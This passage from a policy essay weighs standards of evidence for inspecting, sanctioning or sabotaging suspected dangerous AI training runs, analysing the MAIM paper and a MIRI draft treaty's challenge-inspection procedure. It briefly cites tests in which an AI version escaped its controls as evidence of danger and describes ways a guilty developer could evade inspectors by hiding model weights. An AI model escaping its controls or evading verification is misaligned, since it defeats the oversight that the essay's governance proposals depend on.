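The government would learn more by asking for something an innocent company could easily accept. It could ask the company to switch the site off for ten days while the two countries arrange an inspection, and offer to pay for the lost time, which would cost $24 million at $2 an hour per chip. Satellites could confirm from the building's heat that the machines were off, without anyone seeing the company's code. If 60 per cent of guilty companies and only 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 57 to 89 per cent. A refusal would be weaker evidence if customers depended on the site, because an innocent owner would then have a good reason to refuse.

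At 89 per cent, the suspicion would meet the factual standard for sabotage, but the government would still need evidence that the run was dangerous. Companies have probably already trained models of this size openly without a catastrophe, so size alone is weak evidence. Better evidence would be internal records of AI systems doing research without human supervision, or tests in which an earlier version escaped its controls.

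The bar for sabotage is high because a cheap, deniable measure is tempting even when the evidence is weak, and mistakes are less likely to come to light. An attack that corrupts a model could also damage its safety training, and the developer might release the model without noticing the damage. Very few strikes on training runs would meet the highest standard today, because researchers have no reliable way to show that a system is close to causing a disaster.

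### The MAIM paper and MIRI's draft agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rivals open their data centres to each other, so that nobody attacks one that only serves consumers. It compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. It also suggests that AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complies, since human inspectors might learn secrets by accident. This could provide an independent check if both sides trusted the inspecting software.

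The MAIM paper, however, sets no standard of evidence for sabotage. It predicts that a state will lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the attacker's belief is enough. It also points out that ordinary training is unpredictable, which can hide many cyberattacks. Hidden attacks may avoid open conflict, but a victim who doesn't know about the attack cannot answer the accusation or claim compensation, and no one can check whether the attacker was right.

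MIRI researchers have drafted a much more detailed procedure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and make countries declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A member country that suspects another would proceed as follows:

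1. It notifies the other country, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If this does not resolve the matter, it can ask the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, for a challenge inspection of the suspected site.
3. If the Council agrees, the accused country must grant access within 24 hours. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
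4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attack.

This procedure meets several of the seven requirements. A numerical limit makes the accusation testable, the accused can answer, and there are deadlines. The draft also forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change, a rule that the invasion of Iraq would have broken.

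But the voting rules would make it easier to attack a great power than to inspect it. The Council acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Any member country, however, may take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The draft does not define "credible evidence". Except in an emergency, the country should first try sanctions, visa bans or the UN Security Council. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a Council seat could apparently block a finding against itself.

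Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better voting rule than theirs. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The draft also treats unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Countries can reasonably accept this presumption in advance for penalties such as extra monitoring, but it is a poor basis for bombing, especially since the draft allows attacks on countries that never joined. The attacker must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but need not publish its evidence or its analysts' doubts.

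Scher and colleagues cite the four-day bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions, but they do not discuss the 2003 invasion. The precedent is awkward because Iraq had ended its nuclear programme seven years before the bombing, and the inspectors' long absence afterwards contributed to the mistakes of 2002.

### Can an inquiry keep up with AI?

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines so that governments could wait for a ruling before attacking. Their procedure might bring inspectors to a site in about a week, and the run in the example would take at least three weeks. Smaller violations would take much less time. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. By the same arithmetic, 50,000 would need less than six hours, so inspectors could only discover such a run after it had finished.

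If fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days, as Abecassis thinks possible, even a one-week inquiry would be too slow. The draft lets governments skip the preliminary steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", but an accuser could describe almost any AI project that way. A safer exception would allow only measures that gain time without destroying anything, such as stopping chip deliveries.

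Governments could prepare stronger measures of this kind, such as the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. These could stop a suspicious run quickly and leave weeks for an inquiry. But they would have to be in place before the crisis, and each side would worry that the other might use them to gain an advantage.

Emergency measures should also expire quickly. The draft already has such a rule for technical limits. The head of its technical body can change them immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The same rule could apply to coercion, so that a government could act first but would soon have to produce its evidence.

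### Does disclosure destroy sources?

A government that exposes a project by revealing its intelligence may lose the source, because a target that knows how it was caught can change its communications, hide its equipment or kill an informant. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States built support by publicising its intelligence on Soviet missiles, but the CIA's director later concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978, the United States kept quiet about clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear programme, although publicity would have helped other countries to act.

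Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. Inspectors can then visit the right building without revealing who told them about it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) finds that when the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other changes could also have caused that fall, but the increase in sharing supports their argument more directly.

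In the example, the company could learn the alleged site, dates and number of chips, but the inspectors would keep the engineer's name confidential. Sometimes even the date or place would reveal who had talked. The accuser would then have to choose between protecting the source and using the evidence.

The inspection body would also need enforceable rules against leaks. Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaking, but an undated Washington Institute paper says they cannot be prosecuted for it. Countries that join a new body could remove the doubt by making such leaks a crime under their own laws.

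Secret sharing gives the best-informed governments power because they choose which violations to report. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a warning that governments could misuse such sharing and undermine the agency's independence, with Iraq, Iran and Syria as examples. Russia's governor at the agency raised similar concerns in 2014. An AI inspection body could limit the problem by recording how often each government's tips proved correct and giving less weight to tips from governments with poor records. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing critical to effective verification, despite the risks to both intelligence agencies and inspectors.

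Publicity can also damage the rules. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations shows other countries how common cheating is and makes the cheaters seem more threatening, which can encourage more cheating. This is a good reason to keep the first demand for information private, but a weaker reason for secrecy once a government imposes sanctions or attacks, because the public then bears the consequences of a mistake.

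### Could a guilty company exploit the procedure?

A guilty company could spend the five days before its answer is due, and the 24 hours before inspectors enter, destroying evidence. The servers would be hard to remove, since the example involves about 6,250 of them, each with eight chips and weighing roughly 130 kilograms, for a total of more than 800 tonnes. But a trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on one portable drive.

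Inspectors would therefore be much better at proving that a large training run had taken place than at recovering what it produced. Export controls could remain in force during the inquiry to discourage delay. If the company refused all access, independent experts could examine the accuser's evidence instead. Otherwise, any guilty party could prevent a finding by keeping inspectors out.

Accusers could also exploit the procedure by making repeated accusations to get spies into a rival's laboratories. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country and lets inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement. Requiring accusers to compensate companies for unfounded accusations would further discourage abuse, though it might also deter a poorer country with a genuine suspicion.

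### Who would both Washington and Beijing trust?

The United States and China would probably not rely on a neutral inspector's word for their security. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the shared technical body collected. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing before it began. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve a challenge inspection team.

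If two rival teams read the same power meter and signed the same figure, their agreement would be more convincing than the word of an expert whom either side could call biased. They might still disagree about what the figure meant, so they should publish the agreed measurements separately from their interpretations. The accused could cause delay by using its right to reject inspectors, but the draft reduces this risk by providing for lists of approved inspectors.

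The arrangement would be much less fair to other countries. A company in India or France could face inspectors from the two governments whose companies compete with it, and one of those governments might also be the accuser. Such cases would need a larger body in which both the accuser and the accused recused themselves.

### Would a high bar let a catastrophe through?

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They write that a single superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. On this view, a standard of evidence has failed if it lets one dangerous project finish, even if it protects many harmless projects from coercion.

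This objection is strong, but it applies mainly to the evidence required for attacks. Weak evidence would still justify demands for information, inspections and limits on chips. A strike can also cause an irreversible disaster. By the threshold formula, if a strike had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war as disastrous as superintelligence, it would reduce the total danger only if the project had more than a 6.25 per cent chance of producing superintelligence.

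In the example, there is a 57 per cent chance that the run exists. If such a run had a 2 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, the combined probability would be about 1.1 per cent, and a strike would increase the danger. Even proof that the run existed would raise the combined probability only to 2 per cent. But someone who thought such a run had a 20 per cent chance of producing superintelligence would get a combined probability of 11.4 per cent, and would conclude that the requirements protect a project the government ought to stop.

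No rule of evidence can settle that disagreement, because it is about AI rather than the company. A serious drawback of the requirements is that they would sometimes protect a dangerous project. This drawback would be less serious if governments agreed on limits well below the dangerous level, as MIRI recommends, because they would have more time to investigate a violation before it became a disaster.

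Advocates of force should also be as cautious as they ask rivals to be. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want states to tolerate only about the same risk of losing control of AI. A government that holds a rival to this standard needs a very good reason to accept a 5 per cent risk that its own strike will lead to nuclear war.

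### Could the procedure make a bad decision look respectable?

A government that has already decided to attack could follow the steps for show. It could demand something it expects the accused to refuse, treat the refusal as proof, and cite the procedure as evidence of its restraint. In Iraq, the United States helped send the inspectors back but did not wait for their conclusions.

The accuser should therefore have to say beforehand what finding would clear the accused. In the example, the accuser could promise to drop the claim if power records showed the site had never drawn more than 20 megawatts, or if inspectors found the site was a cryptocurrency mine. The inspection body should also publish how often it clears the accused, since its approval of coercion would mean little if it had never cleared anyone.

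A powerful government could still ignore the result, but legislators and allies could see that it had broken its promise. The United States never named a finding that would have cleared Iraq.
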